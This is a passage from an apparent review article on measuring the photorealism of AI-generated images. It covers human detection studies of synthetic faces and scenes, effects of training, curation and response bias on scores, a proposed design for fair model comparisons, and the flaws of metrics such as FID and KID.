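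The qualifying test also lowers the scores, because raters who have already shown they can spot fakes will make fewer errors than the public would. That suits a benchmark, which needs raters who can detect differences between generators, but StyleGAN's HYPE score of 27.6% probably understates how often its faces would have fooled ordinary people in 2019.

### Faces that people judge more real than photographs

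Within three years, people were mistaking full-size generated faces for photographs about half the time. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, tested 400 faces from StyleGAN2 and 400 photographs. *Synthetic faces*, an earlier account of the experiment by Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), explains how the researchers chose the photographs. For each generated face, a neural network found the most similar faces in FFHQ, and the researchers picked one by hand that had no complicated background or other giveaway. Without this step, viewers might have learned to identify the generated faces by other differences, such as the people being younger or alone in the picture.

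The 315 participants each classified 128 faces as real or generated, one at a time and with no time limit. Their average accuracy was 48.2%, and d′ was −0.09. They showed no response bias, so a tendency to favor one answer does not explain the low score. Scientific American reports that in a separate experiment, 223 people rated the trustworthiness of faces from 1 to 7 and gave generated faces slightly higher ratings than real ones.

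The average of 48.2% hid a difference between White faces and others. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data by race. Participants had judged 69.5% of the generated White faces to be human, compared with 52.2% of the White faces in photographs. For all other faces, the figures were 50.5% for generated images and 51.3% for photographs. Miller and colleagues call the result for White faces hyperrealism, and suggest it arose because about 69% of the faces in StyleGAN2's training data were White.

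They then repeated the test with 124 new participants, using only White faces. The participants judged 65.9% of the generated faces and 51.1% of the photographs to be human. Four of the five faces most often judged to be human were generated.

The d′ in this experiment was −0.49. A viewer who cannot see any difference between generated and real faces has a d′ of zero, so a clearly negative value means that people detect a difference but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Overall, they were right 42.6% of the time. Reversing every answer would have raised this to 57.4%, which means that the total variation distance between the generated and real faces is at least about 0.15. If a generator matched its reference set perfectly, viewers could only guess, so hyperrealism is evidence that this generator did not match its set perfectly.

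To find out what viewers were detecting, Miller and colleagues had 610 other people rate the same faces on 14 qualities, such as symmetry, familiarity and how alive the eyes looked, without telling them that some faces were generated. These raters found the generated faces more average, familiar and attractive, and less memorable. This fits a theory that people store faces according to how far they differ from an average face. A generator that has learned the most common features of its training data may produce too many faces near that average.

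Viewers took good proportions and familiarity as signs of a real person, though both were more common among the generated faces. They correctly took attractiveness and symmetry as signs of a generated face, but these cues affected their judgments less than the misleading ones did. When Miller and colleagues gave the average ratings to a machine-learning program, it classified 94% of the faces correctly, so people could see almost all the information needed to tell the faces apart but did not know how to use it.

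When the other 13 qualities were held constant, viewers were less likely to think a face was human the more attractive it was. This is a small example of realism and taste conflicting, since a developer who adjusted a generator to produce better-looking people might make its portraits less convincing.

The participants who made the most errors on generated faces were also the most confident, so a viewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether a face is real.

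Hyperrealism also occurs with faces made by ChatGPT, not only those made by StyleGAN. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that people judged 62% of the photographs correctly but only 20% of the generated images.

### Why a low hit rate can mislead

A later study tested 664 people on faces from StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, recruited 283 super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, and 381 people with ordinary ability. The researchers used both the one-image and the two-image designs, with 80 generated faces and 80 photographs. Some participants first had about five minutes of training. No one took part in more than one version, so the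 trained and untrained groups were different people. The control group in this table was paid:

| Group | Generated faces caught, one at a time | d′, one at a time | Correct, two images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 42% |
| Controls, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 48% |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 54% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | 64% |

PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* reported hit rates of 31% and 41% for untrained people and added that a random guess would be right around 50% of the time. But 50% is the chance level for accuracy over both kinds of image, not for the hit rate, which counts only the generated images. Someone who guesses "not real" at random for 30% of the images will catch about 30% of the fakes and reject about 30% of the photographs.

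The two hit rates have different explanations. A viewer with the super-recognisers' average d′ and response bias would call 38% of the generated faces and 37% of the photographs "not real", so she would be guessing, with a bias towards "real". A viewer with the control group's averages would call 28% of the generated faces and 46% of the photographs "not real". She would judge generated faces to be real more often than photographs, as Miller and colleagues' participants did.

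The two-image test confirms this. One of the two faces was always generated, so a general tendency to answer "real" could not affect the result, yet the untrained controls were right only 42% of the time.

### Who is better at it

Super-recognisers have shown a modest advantage in more than one experiment. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues compared 36 super-recognisers with 89 motivated volunteers after removing faces with visible flaws. The super-recognisers averaged 57.3% and the volunteers 50.7%, according to Dolan (2026) in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*. Some volunteers beat some super-recognisers.

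Dunn and colleagues also report that the super-recognisers did 15% better than a more typical sample. If those are percentage points, the typical sample scored about 42%, which matches both the 42.6% in Miller and colleagues' experiment and the two-image result for Gray and colleagues' controls. If so, using motivated volunteers instead of typical participants raised scores by about eight points with the same generator, about as much as truncation changed StyleGAN's HYPE score. But motivation may not always help, because Gray and colleagues also tested unpaid volunteers of ordinary ability, who did no better than the paid controls.

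Skill with faces may not explain why some people do better. Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* describes a test on which the ability to tell similar objects of any kind apart best predicted success. Intelligence, face recognition and experience with AI did not predict it. This may be compatible with the super-recogniser results, since Gray and colleagues note that super-recognisers also outperform other people on some tasks without faces. Scores on the Vanderbilt test were stable when people retook it, so an average near chance can hide some viewers who are consistently good.

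### Training people to look for flaws

Nightingale and Farid taught 219 new participants about common flaws in generated faces and told them after each answer whether it was right. Average accuracy was 59.0%, about 11 points higher than in the untrained group.

Gray and colleagues used a similar method, showing participants six generated faces with visible faults, such as a tooth in the exact centre of the mouth or an odd-looking hairline, followed by ten practice faces with feedback. The control group's hit rate was 20 points higher with this training, at 51% instead of 31%, but most of the difference came from response bias, because only untrained people tended to answer "real". For a viewer with the control group's average sensitivity (d′), the change in bias alone would have raised the share of generated faces detected from 28% to 40%. The improvement in sensitivity would then have raised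 it to 49%. In the two-image test, where this kind of bias has no effect, the control group scored only six points higher with training.

Training removed hyperrealism in the control group, but the group still performed at chance. Super-recognisers became better at telling generated images from photographs, reaching a d′ of 0.74. Gray and colleagues had expected training to help super-recognisers less if they already relied on visible flaws. It helped both groups about equally, so the researchers suggest that super-recognisers use other cues.

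Training of this kind may not work for long. A software update or a different prompt can remove the flaws that people have learned to look for (Macdonald, 2026, *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*).

### Training people to use overall impressions

In February 2026, Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* concluded from the super-recognisers' limited success that people could not easily learn to spot generated faces. Four months later, a team that included several of the same researchers published evidence to the contrary.

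Dawel, George and colleagues trained 45 people to attend to the whole face in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*. Yildirim (2026) describes the procedure in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*. Participants first took a detection test. They then viewed six blocks of 96 faces, each labelled as real or generated, and rated the faces on qualities such as symmetry, attractiveness, expressiveness and memorability. Nobody told them which qualities went with which kind of face. Afterwards they took another detection test on faces that had not appeared in the training.

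All 45 participants improved after the training. Average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best participants came close to a perfect score. Their confidence also began to match their accuracy. Dawel and colleagues gave a control group the test twice without the training and found that practice did not explain the gains. A team in Canada then repeated the training online. The University of Victoria's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* reports an improvement of nearly 30% in less than an hour.

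This is a much larger effect than Gray and colleagues found, but accuracy that "nearly doubled" probably started well below chance, as in the earlier experiments with StyleGAN faces. An average that starts at 50% can nearly double only if almost everyone ends up almost perfect, and here only the best participants did. Part of the gain would then have come from participants learning that the faces they found most natural were often the generated ones. Someone who goes from 35% to 65% has nearly doubled her accuracy, but she could have scored 65% at the start by reversing her answers.

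The training was also specific to StyleGAN faces. The University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* quotes Dawel as saying that the team does not yet know whether the training works on faces from other generators, and is working to make the benefits last. Gray and colleagues cite another training study in which the effect lasted at least 20 days.

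### What a realism score means if viewers can improve

Training raised viewers' accuracy from 48.2% to 59.0% in Nightingale and Farid's study, but the images were unchanged, so the total variation distance between StyleGAN2's faces and the photographs stayed the same. Viewers' accuracy sets only a lower limit on that distance, which makes the higher score with training more informative about the generator. It shows that the distance is at least about 0.18.

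The untrained score is still valid for estimating how many people a fake profile picture would deceive, since most people who come across one have had no training. To measure how closely a generator matches real photographs, a researcher should instead test the best viewers she can find and give them feedback, and a generator that passes the first test can fail this one.

Tests can track progress only if their viewers are comparable. If a laboratory tests one generator on paid participants and its successor on super-recognisers, the successor may score worse even if it produces more realistic images. The public may also get better at spotting generated images as it sees more of them, which would lower a generator's score over the years even if its output did not change.

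What the viewers have learned also matters. A forger can throw out a picture with an impossible hand, but that does not correct a set in which too many faces look average. The generated faces used by Miller and colleagues had no obvious flaws, yet the ratings still separated them from the photographs. Dawel and colleagues therefore argue that training based on overall impressions should stay useful for longer than training to spot visible flaws. They may be right, but a forger who knew about the research could choose a less symmetrical face, and a developer could train a generator to produce more distinctive ones.

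Viewers trained on an older generator's images can make a new generator look better than it is. If they have learned to recognise StyleGAN's average-looking faces and then see images from a generator with different faults, their accuracy may fall because the new images are closer to photographs or because the viewers are looking for the wrong faults. To find out which, an experimenter can train a fresh group on labelled examples from the new generator and test them on images they haven't seen.

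## Large studies and comparisons between older and newer models

The research group Epoch AI has made the most direct comparison between old and new generators. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that US adults identify images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 54% of the time.

Taken at face value, that is a large change. If the figures are overall accuracy on an even mix of photographs and generated images, an unbiased viewer's sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.11 to 0.20. Ordinary Americans would have gone from fairly good at the task to barely better than chance.

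The figures could also be hit rates, which depend on how suspicious the viewers are. Someone who catches 71% of generated images and wrongly rejects 40% of photographs has the same d′, 0.81, as someone who catches 54% and wrongly rejects 24%. If different people judged the old and new images, the second group being more trusting could explain the whole drop.

Epoch AI's summary doesn't specify which kind of percentage this is. It also omits the sample size, the prompts, how the group chose the images and photographs, and whether the same people judged both generations. Studies with fuller descriptions show that some of these choices can move a score by 17 points on their own.

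### What gives a generated image away

The largest of those studies, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), collected 749,828 judgements from 50,444 visitors to a public website between February and August 2024. The judgements covered 1,083 images, many of which appeared only in a follow-up test. In the main phase, visitors made almost 540,000 judgements of 450 generated images and 149 photographs.

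The researchers first gathered the photographs, all of people. They then used Midjourney, Adobe's Firefly and the freely available Stable Diffusion to make more than 3,000 images of similar scenes, and kept 450 that did not look generated at first glance.

Visitors correctly identified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the photographs, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. These averages exclude 68 generated images and four photographs that more than 90% of visitors got right, because the researchers wanted to study ambiguous cases. Including the 68 generated images would raise the 76% to about 79%. Among visitors who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of their first ten right, compared with the roughly 1% expected from guessing.

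A crowded scene gives a generator more chances to make a mistake, and Kamali and colleagues conclude that viewers detect generated images more accurately as scenes become more complex. Their averages only partly support this. Visitors caught 72.7% of generated portraits, 77.2% of full-length pictures of one person and 76.2% of posed groups, but only 73.4% of candid groups, the most complex scenes. The team had found obvious faults especially hard to avoid in anything but portraits, so dropping the images that were easiest to spot may have hidden some of the effect. The difference is clearer among the most deceptive images. The hardest tenth of the set included 16% of the portraits, compared with 3% of the posed groups.

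Portraits have simple poses and blurred backgrounds, which leave little to check. Photographers also retouch them. Visitors recognised only 71.1% of the real portraits as real, the lowest figure for any kind of photograph in the test, so a taste for flawless skin makes both real and generated portraits harder to identify.

The researchers sorted the visible faults, or artifacts, into five kinds. They then looked for them in the 218 generated images that fewer than 80% of visitors had caught, and compared the results with visitors' written reasons for calling an image generated:

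| Kind of artifact | Example | Share of the 218 images | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | A hand with an extra finger | 51% | 61% |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin or a cinematic look | 39% | 30% |
| Functional | A backpack strap that merges into a jacket | 59% | 21% |
| Violation of physics | Shadows that point in different directions | 9% | 15% |
| Sociocultural | Swimwear at a funeral | 6% | 4% |

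The two columns of percentages are only roughly comparable, because the comments also covered easier images and a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sorted them. Still, visitors seem to have looked mostly at bodies, although the most common faults were in objects. Average accuracy was almost the same for the three common kinds of fault, at 64% or 65%. But accuracy was close to chance (40–60%) for 33% of the images with a functional fault, compared with 21% of those with an anatomical fault and 22% of those with a stylistic one.

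Visitors identified generated images more accurately when they had longer to look. After each visitor's first five images, the website randomly varied how long each image stayed on screen. Visitors were right about 72% of the time on both generated images and photographs with one second to look, and about 77% with five seconds. After that, accuracy on photographs levelled off, while accuracy on generated images rose to 80% at ten seconds and 82% at twenty. Kamali and colleagues point out that a longer look may reveal a decisive clue in a generated image, but photographs rarely contain one. Extra time helped most with functional faults, which are often away from the main subject.

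Visitors did no better than guessing on 43% of the generated images when they had one second to look, and on 17% when they had unlimited time. The same generator can therefore look much more advanced in a test that resembles scrolling through social media than in one that resembles an investigation.

### How much curation changes the result

Curation means selecting a generator's best outputs before anyone takes the test. To measure its effect, Kamali and colleagues sampled 39 of their hand-picked images and generated at least 11 more from each one's prompt. They then put all 482 new images on the website.

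Visitors found the hand-picked images harder to detect than 84% of the new ones. For one prompt, they detected the Stable Diffusion image that the team had chosen in only 37% of judgements. Their accuracy on twelve new images from the same prompt ranged from 42% to 83%, with a median of 59%. The spread within that prompt was more than twice the gap between old and new models in Epoch AI's figures.

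On average, hand-picking images lowered the detection rate by 7.8 percentage points for Midjourney, 16.9 for Stable Diffusion and 19.0 for Firefly. A researcher who compared random outputs from an old generator with hand-picked outputs from a new one could therefore find a 17-point drop in detection even if the technology had not improved. Comparing hand-picked old outputs with random new ones would hide real progress.

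Images that visitors had identified as generated only 30–50% of the time had a 31-point advantage over new outputs. A curator should expect a smaller gain, because the researchers grouped the images by how well they had already fooled people, and an unusually successful image will tend to beat others from the same prompt.

The prompt also affects how easily people detect generated images. If people found a curated image easy to detect, they tended to find new images from the same prompt easy to detect too (a correlation of 0.53). A request for a portrait of a blond faculty member repeatedly produced convincing images, while a request for a family photo of an astronaut in her suit with her husband and two toddlers did not. So even with random outputs, a tester can raise or lower a model's score by choosing different prompts.

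### Tests with other images and other viewers

*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Microsoft online quiz in which about 12,500 people made roughly 287,000 judgements and got 62% right. The paper came out in July 2025, but the answers date from one week in August 2024. The generators include DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6.

Players correctly identified 63% of the generated images and about 60% of the photographs, for a d′ of about 0.6, so they had a limited but real ability to tell the images apart. These figures are a fairer summary than the one given by Roca and colleagues, who describe the overall score of 62% as slightly better than flipping a coin. Two thirds of the judgements were about generated images, so a player who answered "generated" every time would have scored about 68%.

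GANs, the oldest technology in the quiz, were among the most deceptive. Players were wrong more than half the time about GAN faces, and about real photographs in which a program had replaced one object. They did better on images from DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Roca and colleagues think the difference is due to style. The GANs learned from amateur-looking pictures, while developers tune most diffusion models towards a polished studio look that the public now recognises. If they are right, players were partly detecting the developers' taste, and a newer model could do worse on a test of realism because its developers had tuned it to produce beautiful images.

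A polished look can also make real photographs seem generated. The image that players got wrong most often was a real photograph of US troops in Afghanistan, with dramatic light and helicopter blades frozen by a fast shutter. Only 12.6% of answers for that image were correct.

The quiz can't rank the generators because Roca and colleagues deliberately mixed convincing images with obviously faulty ones, in different proportions for each generator. They meant to show people a realistic range, not to compare models.

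In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025) tested 104 German-speaking adults in April 2025 on scenes without people. Participants saw 25 photographs of landscapes, buildings and interiors and 25 generated images, five from each of five freely available models. They classified 63.7% of all 50 images correctly, though the abstract presents this figure as the share of generated images they identified. They correctly identified about 68% of the generated images and 59% of the photographs.

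Participants recognized 87% of the images from Kolors as AI-generated, but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. On the FLUX.1-dev images, the more confident they were, the worse they did. The 29% comes from five hand-picked images, so it is weak evidence that FLUX.1-dev had almost solved photorealism. Some of the prompts also asked for the style of Unreal Engine, software for making video games, so participants who thought an image looked artificial may have noticed a style the researchers had requested.

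The lowest score in this group comes from a test designed to be hard. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, drew photographs of men and women from a large collection of captioned web images, used their captions as prompts for Midjourney v7, and picked the most realistic results by hand. The 165 participants were right 53.76% of the time, correctly identifying 51.78% of the generated images and 55.76% of the photographs.

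Pavão accepts that hand-picking the images biases the result, but defends the choice by arguing that people who share generated portraits also pick the best ones. That is a good argument for a study of deception, but the title makes a claim about generated images in general, which a hand-picked set cannot support. Even within the set, accuracy on single images ranged from 26% to 87%.

Furze also used Midjourney v7, with four-word prompts, and got glossy portraits he considered obviously artificial. Pavão wrote fuller descriptions and used two settings, a "raw" style and a low "stylize" value, that reduce the styling Midjourney adds. He then discarded images that still looked stylised. The same model can therefore fail or nearly pass a test of photorealism, depending on who uses it.

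### Why the percentages do not make a trend

The table lists these results by date to help show any trend, with two more studies added at the ends. The d′ values are rough because they are calculated from all participants' pooled answers.

| Study | Date of test or images | Generated images caught | Photographs recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) | 2023 | 56% | 67% | 0.6 |
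| Kamali and colleagues | February–June 2024 | 76% | 74% | 1.3 |
| Roca and colleagues | August 2024 | 63% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Högemann and colleagues | April 2025 | 68% | 59% | 0.7 |
| Pavão | 2025 | 52% | 56% | 0.2 |
| *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) | 2025 | 85% | 86% | 2.1 |

These results are not a plausible history of progress, because they would mean that generators got much worse in early 2024, recovered by August, became nearly perfect in 2025 and then got drastically worse the same year. Sensitivity in Microsoft's quiz was almost the same as in the 2023 study, although the quiz included newer generators.

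The last two rows best show how much results can differ between tests, even when both use pictures of people from 2025 generators. Pavão's participants identified about half of the generated images, while the young adults in the other study identified 80.4% of the portraits from ChatGPT-4o and 88.9% of those from Google's Imagen 3. About two thirds of those young adults said that a painting-like or artificial quality had helped them decide. Pavão chose settings and images to avoid that quality.

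The viewers differ too. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), which also used portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, found that accuracy depended on viewers' age and device. It warns against treating its results as a stable ranking of models. Pavão recruited mainly through personal and professional networks and suspects that his participants knew more about AI than most people. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, 2026) reports that a 30-minute course raised 32 analysts' accuracy by 9 points overall and by 14.2 points on photographs.

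Studies also disagree on which subjects are hardest to judge. Högemann and colleagues describe one experiment in which participants scored 46.6% on faces and 54.4% on landscapes, and another in which they scored about 65% on people and 56.5% on landscapes. A researcher who tested faces one year and landscapes the next could see scores rise or fall just because the subject changed.

The choice of real photographs may affect the results of these tests, though it is easy to overlook. Högemann and colleagues took theirs from Unsplash and Pixabay, where photographers share attractive pictures for free use. A polished generated landscape is unlikely to look out of place beside such pictures. Microsoft's quiz included dramatic archive photographs, and Pavão drew at random from web images and then filtered them for quality. In all three tests, people recognised 60% of the real photographs or fewer,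 compared with 74% for Kamali and colleagues. Some of that gap may come from one team's more careful choice of photographs rather than from the generators.

### Suspicion can lower scores while generators stand still

People who have read a lot about fakes may start to doubt every image they see. Suppose a viewer has a d′ of 1 and no response bias, so that she is right about 69% of the time on both generated images and photographs. A few years later the images are the same, but she needs much less evidence to call one generated, which moves her cut-off by one standard deviation. She now catches 93% of the generated images but recognises only 31% of the photographs. Her overall accuracy has dropped from 69% to 62%, and someone could report this drop as progress in image generation.

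Accuracy on photographs is therefore worth tracking separately, and one survey company has done so. Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* covers three surveys of US adults:

| Survey | Generated images caught | Photographs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 56% | 57% |
| October 2024 | 48% | 51% |
| September 2025 | 52% | 49% |

Between 2023 and 2024, people correctly identified a smaller share of both generated images and photographs, so they became worse at telling that year's images from that year's photographs. Growing suspicion alone would have led them to catch more generated images while recognising fewer photographs. The changes between 2024 and 2025 fit that pattern, but they are small. About 300 people took part each time, and with six or seven images of each kind, the choice of pictures could easily shift the results by a few points.

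The surveys don't isolate the generator either, because the set of photographs changed along with it. *Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?* (Lee, 2024) describes the second survey, which used images from FLUX.1, and the third used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The number of photographs went from seven to six. The share of respondents who felt confident or extremely confident that they could tell the difference did rise, from 31% in 2023 to 42% in 2025.

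IPLab, an Italian research group, uses the term "impostor bias" for the tendency to doubt images, even authentic ones. It reports this bias along with accuracy of 47–55%, close to chance, in its own experiments.

Participants in the experiment by Högemann and colleagues did about as well as people in earlier studies, despite judging images from more advanced models. The researchers suggest that people may be getting better at spotting anomalies, or more careful about it. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, treats the same experiment as a sign that people do worse as models advance. The experiment was run only once, with one group of people, so it can't show which reading is right.

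### A fair comparison between old and new models

To isolate technical change, a researcher would have to hold everything else fixed. She could start by choosing photographs of a specific kind, such as holiday snapshots, and writing a plain description of each. She would then give the same descriptions to every model, old and new. Pavão's use of real captions is a good example to follow here because it matches the subjects of the generated images to those of the photographs.

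Identical prompts can favor some models. Kamali and colleagues got better results by adding words such as "hyper-realistic" and the name of a type of film, but a phrase that helps one model may do nothing for another. A first round with identical prompts would measure what an ordinary user gets. A second round could give an operator the same amount of time to adjust the prompts for each model, to measure what a determined user can get.

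The researcher would then generate several images from each prompt and choose which to use at random. If she also wanted to test how well the models could deceive viewers, someone who did not know which model made which images could pick the best of, say, twenty from each model. She should not report only the results for the hand-picked images, because they also depend on the skill of the person who picked them.

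Finally, the same viewers would judge everything in one session, with images from all the models and the photographs in random order. This has a useful mathematical consequence. A viewer does not know which model made an image, so she has a single false-alarm rate, $F$, for the whole session. Sensitivity to each model's images is $z(H) - z(F)$, and the second term disappears from the difference:

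$$d'_{\text{old}} - d'_{\text{new}} = z(H_{\text{old}}) - z(H_{\text{new}})$$

Her level of suspicion therefore no longer matters. If Epoch AI's 71% and 54% are hit rates from a session like this, sensitivity fell by 0.45, however people judged the photographs. That would be solid evidence of progress, though the drop would be only half the 0.91 implied by treating the figures as overall accuracy.

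The test would also need many images, because a large number of answers about a few images can make a study look more informative than it is. Högemann and colleagues collected 5,200 answers about 50 images but calculated that these carried about as much information as 197 independent answers, because answers about the same image tend to agree. By the same calculation, collecting 52,000 answers would raise that number only to about 205 if ten times as many participants judged the same 50 images, but to nearly 2,000 if 104 people judged each of 500 images.

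Measured against this design, the studies compare as follows:

| Study | Old and new models | Same prompts | Random outputs | Same photographs | All models in one session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das (Epoch AI) | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kamali and colleagues, main phase | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kamali and colleagues, follow-up | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Roca and colleagues | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
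| Högemann and colleagues | No | Shared template | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pavão | One model only | Yes | No | Yes | One model only |
| Conjointly | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No | No |

Only Epoch AI's comparison might meet every condition, but its summary doesn't make clear whether it does. The follow-up by Kamali and colleagues meets nearly all of them, but they designed it to compare curated images with uncurated ones. For older generators, Zhou and colleagues' HYPE benchmark came fairly close to meeting the conditions in 2019. Each run used new raters, but the gap between the weakest GAN and StyleGAN was so wide that it is hard to explain by anything except the images.

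Even a perfect session could exaggerate progress. By 2026, viewers have had years to get used to the look of early Midjourney images, so they may recognize more of them as generated than people did when the images were new. Their familiarity with the old style would then look like a fault in the old model. Examination boards face a similar problem when they compare students from different years, and they deal with it by reusing some questions. An experimenter could likewise show a fixed set of generated images and photographs to a new sample of the public every year. Any change in the score on that set would have to come from the viewers.

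## Metrics that compare sets of generated and real images

Tests with human participants are slow and expensive, and a developer may want to score a generator many times while training it. A program can score images much faster. *TRIG* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a metric that can process 50,000 images in about four minutes.

These metrics turn each image into a list of numbers, then measure how far the generated set's numbers are from the real set's. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) has been the standard one for nearly a decade.

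### How FID works

FID runs each image through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. FID stops before the final classification and records 2,048 numbers, called features, for each image.

The program then summarises each set of images by the mean of every feature and by a covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. Finally, it treats each set as a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions and calculates the Fréchet distance between the two curves:

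$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of the real images, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are those of the generated ones. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The first term is zero if the means match, and the second if the covariances match. FID is the smallest possible average of the squared distances that the points in one bell-shaped cloud would have to move to turn it into the other.

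The formula is easier to follow with only one feature per image. The matrices are then ordinary variances, and the distance becomes

$$(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature is brightness, and that real photographs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the distance for three generators, along with the accuracy of an ideal judge who sees one image at a time and knows both distributions:

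| Generator | Mean | Standard deviation | Fréchet distance | Ideal judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, too bright | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 60% |
| Bell curve, too little variety | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 66% |
| Only −1 and +1, equally often | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The first two generators have the same score, although one has the wrong mean brightness and the other rarely makes a very dark or very bright picture. A developer who saw only the score would not know which fault to fix. The third generator gets a perfect score because its mean and standard deviation are exactly right. But the judge could identify all its pictures, because a photograph almost never has a brightness of exactly −1 or +1.

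Using more features does not solve this problem. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) proves that for any set of real images whose features vary at all, some different distribution of features has the same mean and covariance, and therefore an FID of zero. He also took 512 images of random noise and adjusted the pixels until their Inception features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 held-out real photographs. No ordinary generator would produce such pictures, but they show that a set of images can get a better FID than real photographs without containing any recognisable objects.

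### Other ways to score a set

The Inception Score is older than FID and uses no reference set. It uses the class probabilities that Inception-v3 assigns to each generated image:

$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}[p(y|x) \,\|\, p(y)]\right)$$

where $p(y|x)$ is the network's probability for each class given image $x$, and $p(y)$ is the overall frequency of the classes. The score is high if the network is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. Borji (2021), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, points out that a generator could get a high score by memorising one picture from each ImageNet class.

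Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses the same features as FID but does not summarise them with a bell curve. A formula called a kernel, $k$, gives a similarity for every pair of images, and the metric compares the average similarities within and between the two sets:

$$\mathbb{E}[k(g, g')] + \mathbb{E}[k(r, r')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(g, r)]$$

Here $g$ and $g'$ are generated images, and $r$ and $r'$ are real ones. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three terms cancel on average. KID's usual kernel is a cubic polynomial, so it compares only the mean, variance and lopsidedness of the features. The generator that produces only −1 and +1 matches the photographs on all three, so its true KID is also zero.

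CMMD uses the same expression with a different kernel, one that can in principle detect any difference between two distributions. It also replaces Inception with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

Precision and recall are meant to measure fidelity and variety separately. For precision, the program draws a sphere around each real image's features, just large enough to reach, for instance, its fifth-nearest real neighbour, and calculates the share of generated images that fall inside any sphere. For recall, it draws the spheres around the generated images and calculates the share of real images that fall inside. A generator that produced one flawless face a thousand times would have a precision near 1 and a recall near 0.

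A high precision can also mean that a generator's pictures are too typical. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66 for a set of real ImageNet photographs. For VAR-d30, a generator with 2 billion parameters, they measured 0.82 and 0.59. The higher precision probably means that VAR-d30 produces fewer unusual pictures than a real collection contains, not that its pictures are more realistic than photographs.

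### How a score can change when the generator does not

FID depends on the number of images used to calculate it. The averages of two sets from the same source differ slightly by chance, and because FID squares the differences, these errors add up instead of cancelling. With one feature and 100 images in each set, the expected distance between two real sets is about 0.03. With 2,048 features, FID requires estimating about 2.1 million separate variances and covariances, so the error can be very large. When Chen compared two sets of real images from the same collection, the FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000.

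Researchers therefore usually generate 50,000 images. Using the same number for every generator does not completely solve the problem, because the size of the error also depends on the generator, according to Borji. One remedy is to calculate FID at several sample sizes, fit a line through the results, and extend the line to an infinite sample. KID does not have this bias, although it still varies from sample to sample.

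FID also depends on how images are shrunk. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, calculated an FID of 5.30 for a version of StyleGAN2 on faces from FFHQ, compared with the 4.30 its developers had reported, and traced the whole difference to how each team had reduced the photographs from 1,024 pixels to 256. The three best face generators in their study had FIDs within 0.8 of one another, so a difference in resizing alone could change a ranking. Borji describes a standard program that keeps these choices the same across evaluations.

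FID figures from different papers are hard to compare. The diffusion model DiT-XL/2 has an FID of 2.27 in its developers' paper, 2.80 in the study by Stein and colleagues and 2.18 in the one by Xu and colleagues. An improvement of 0.3 between two papers may therefore not reflect any difference in the images.

### Features trained to name objects

A network that names the object in a photograph has to detect what distinguishes a bed from a sofa, but it can ignore much of the rest of the image. Stein and colleagues mapped the parts of images that most affected the Fréchet distance. With Inception, these parts were usually outside the person's face in portraits and tended to be a single object in bedrooms. A malformed ear could therefore have little effect on the score.

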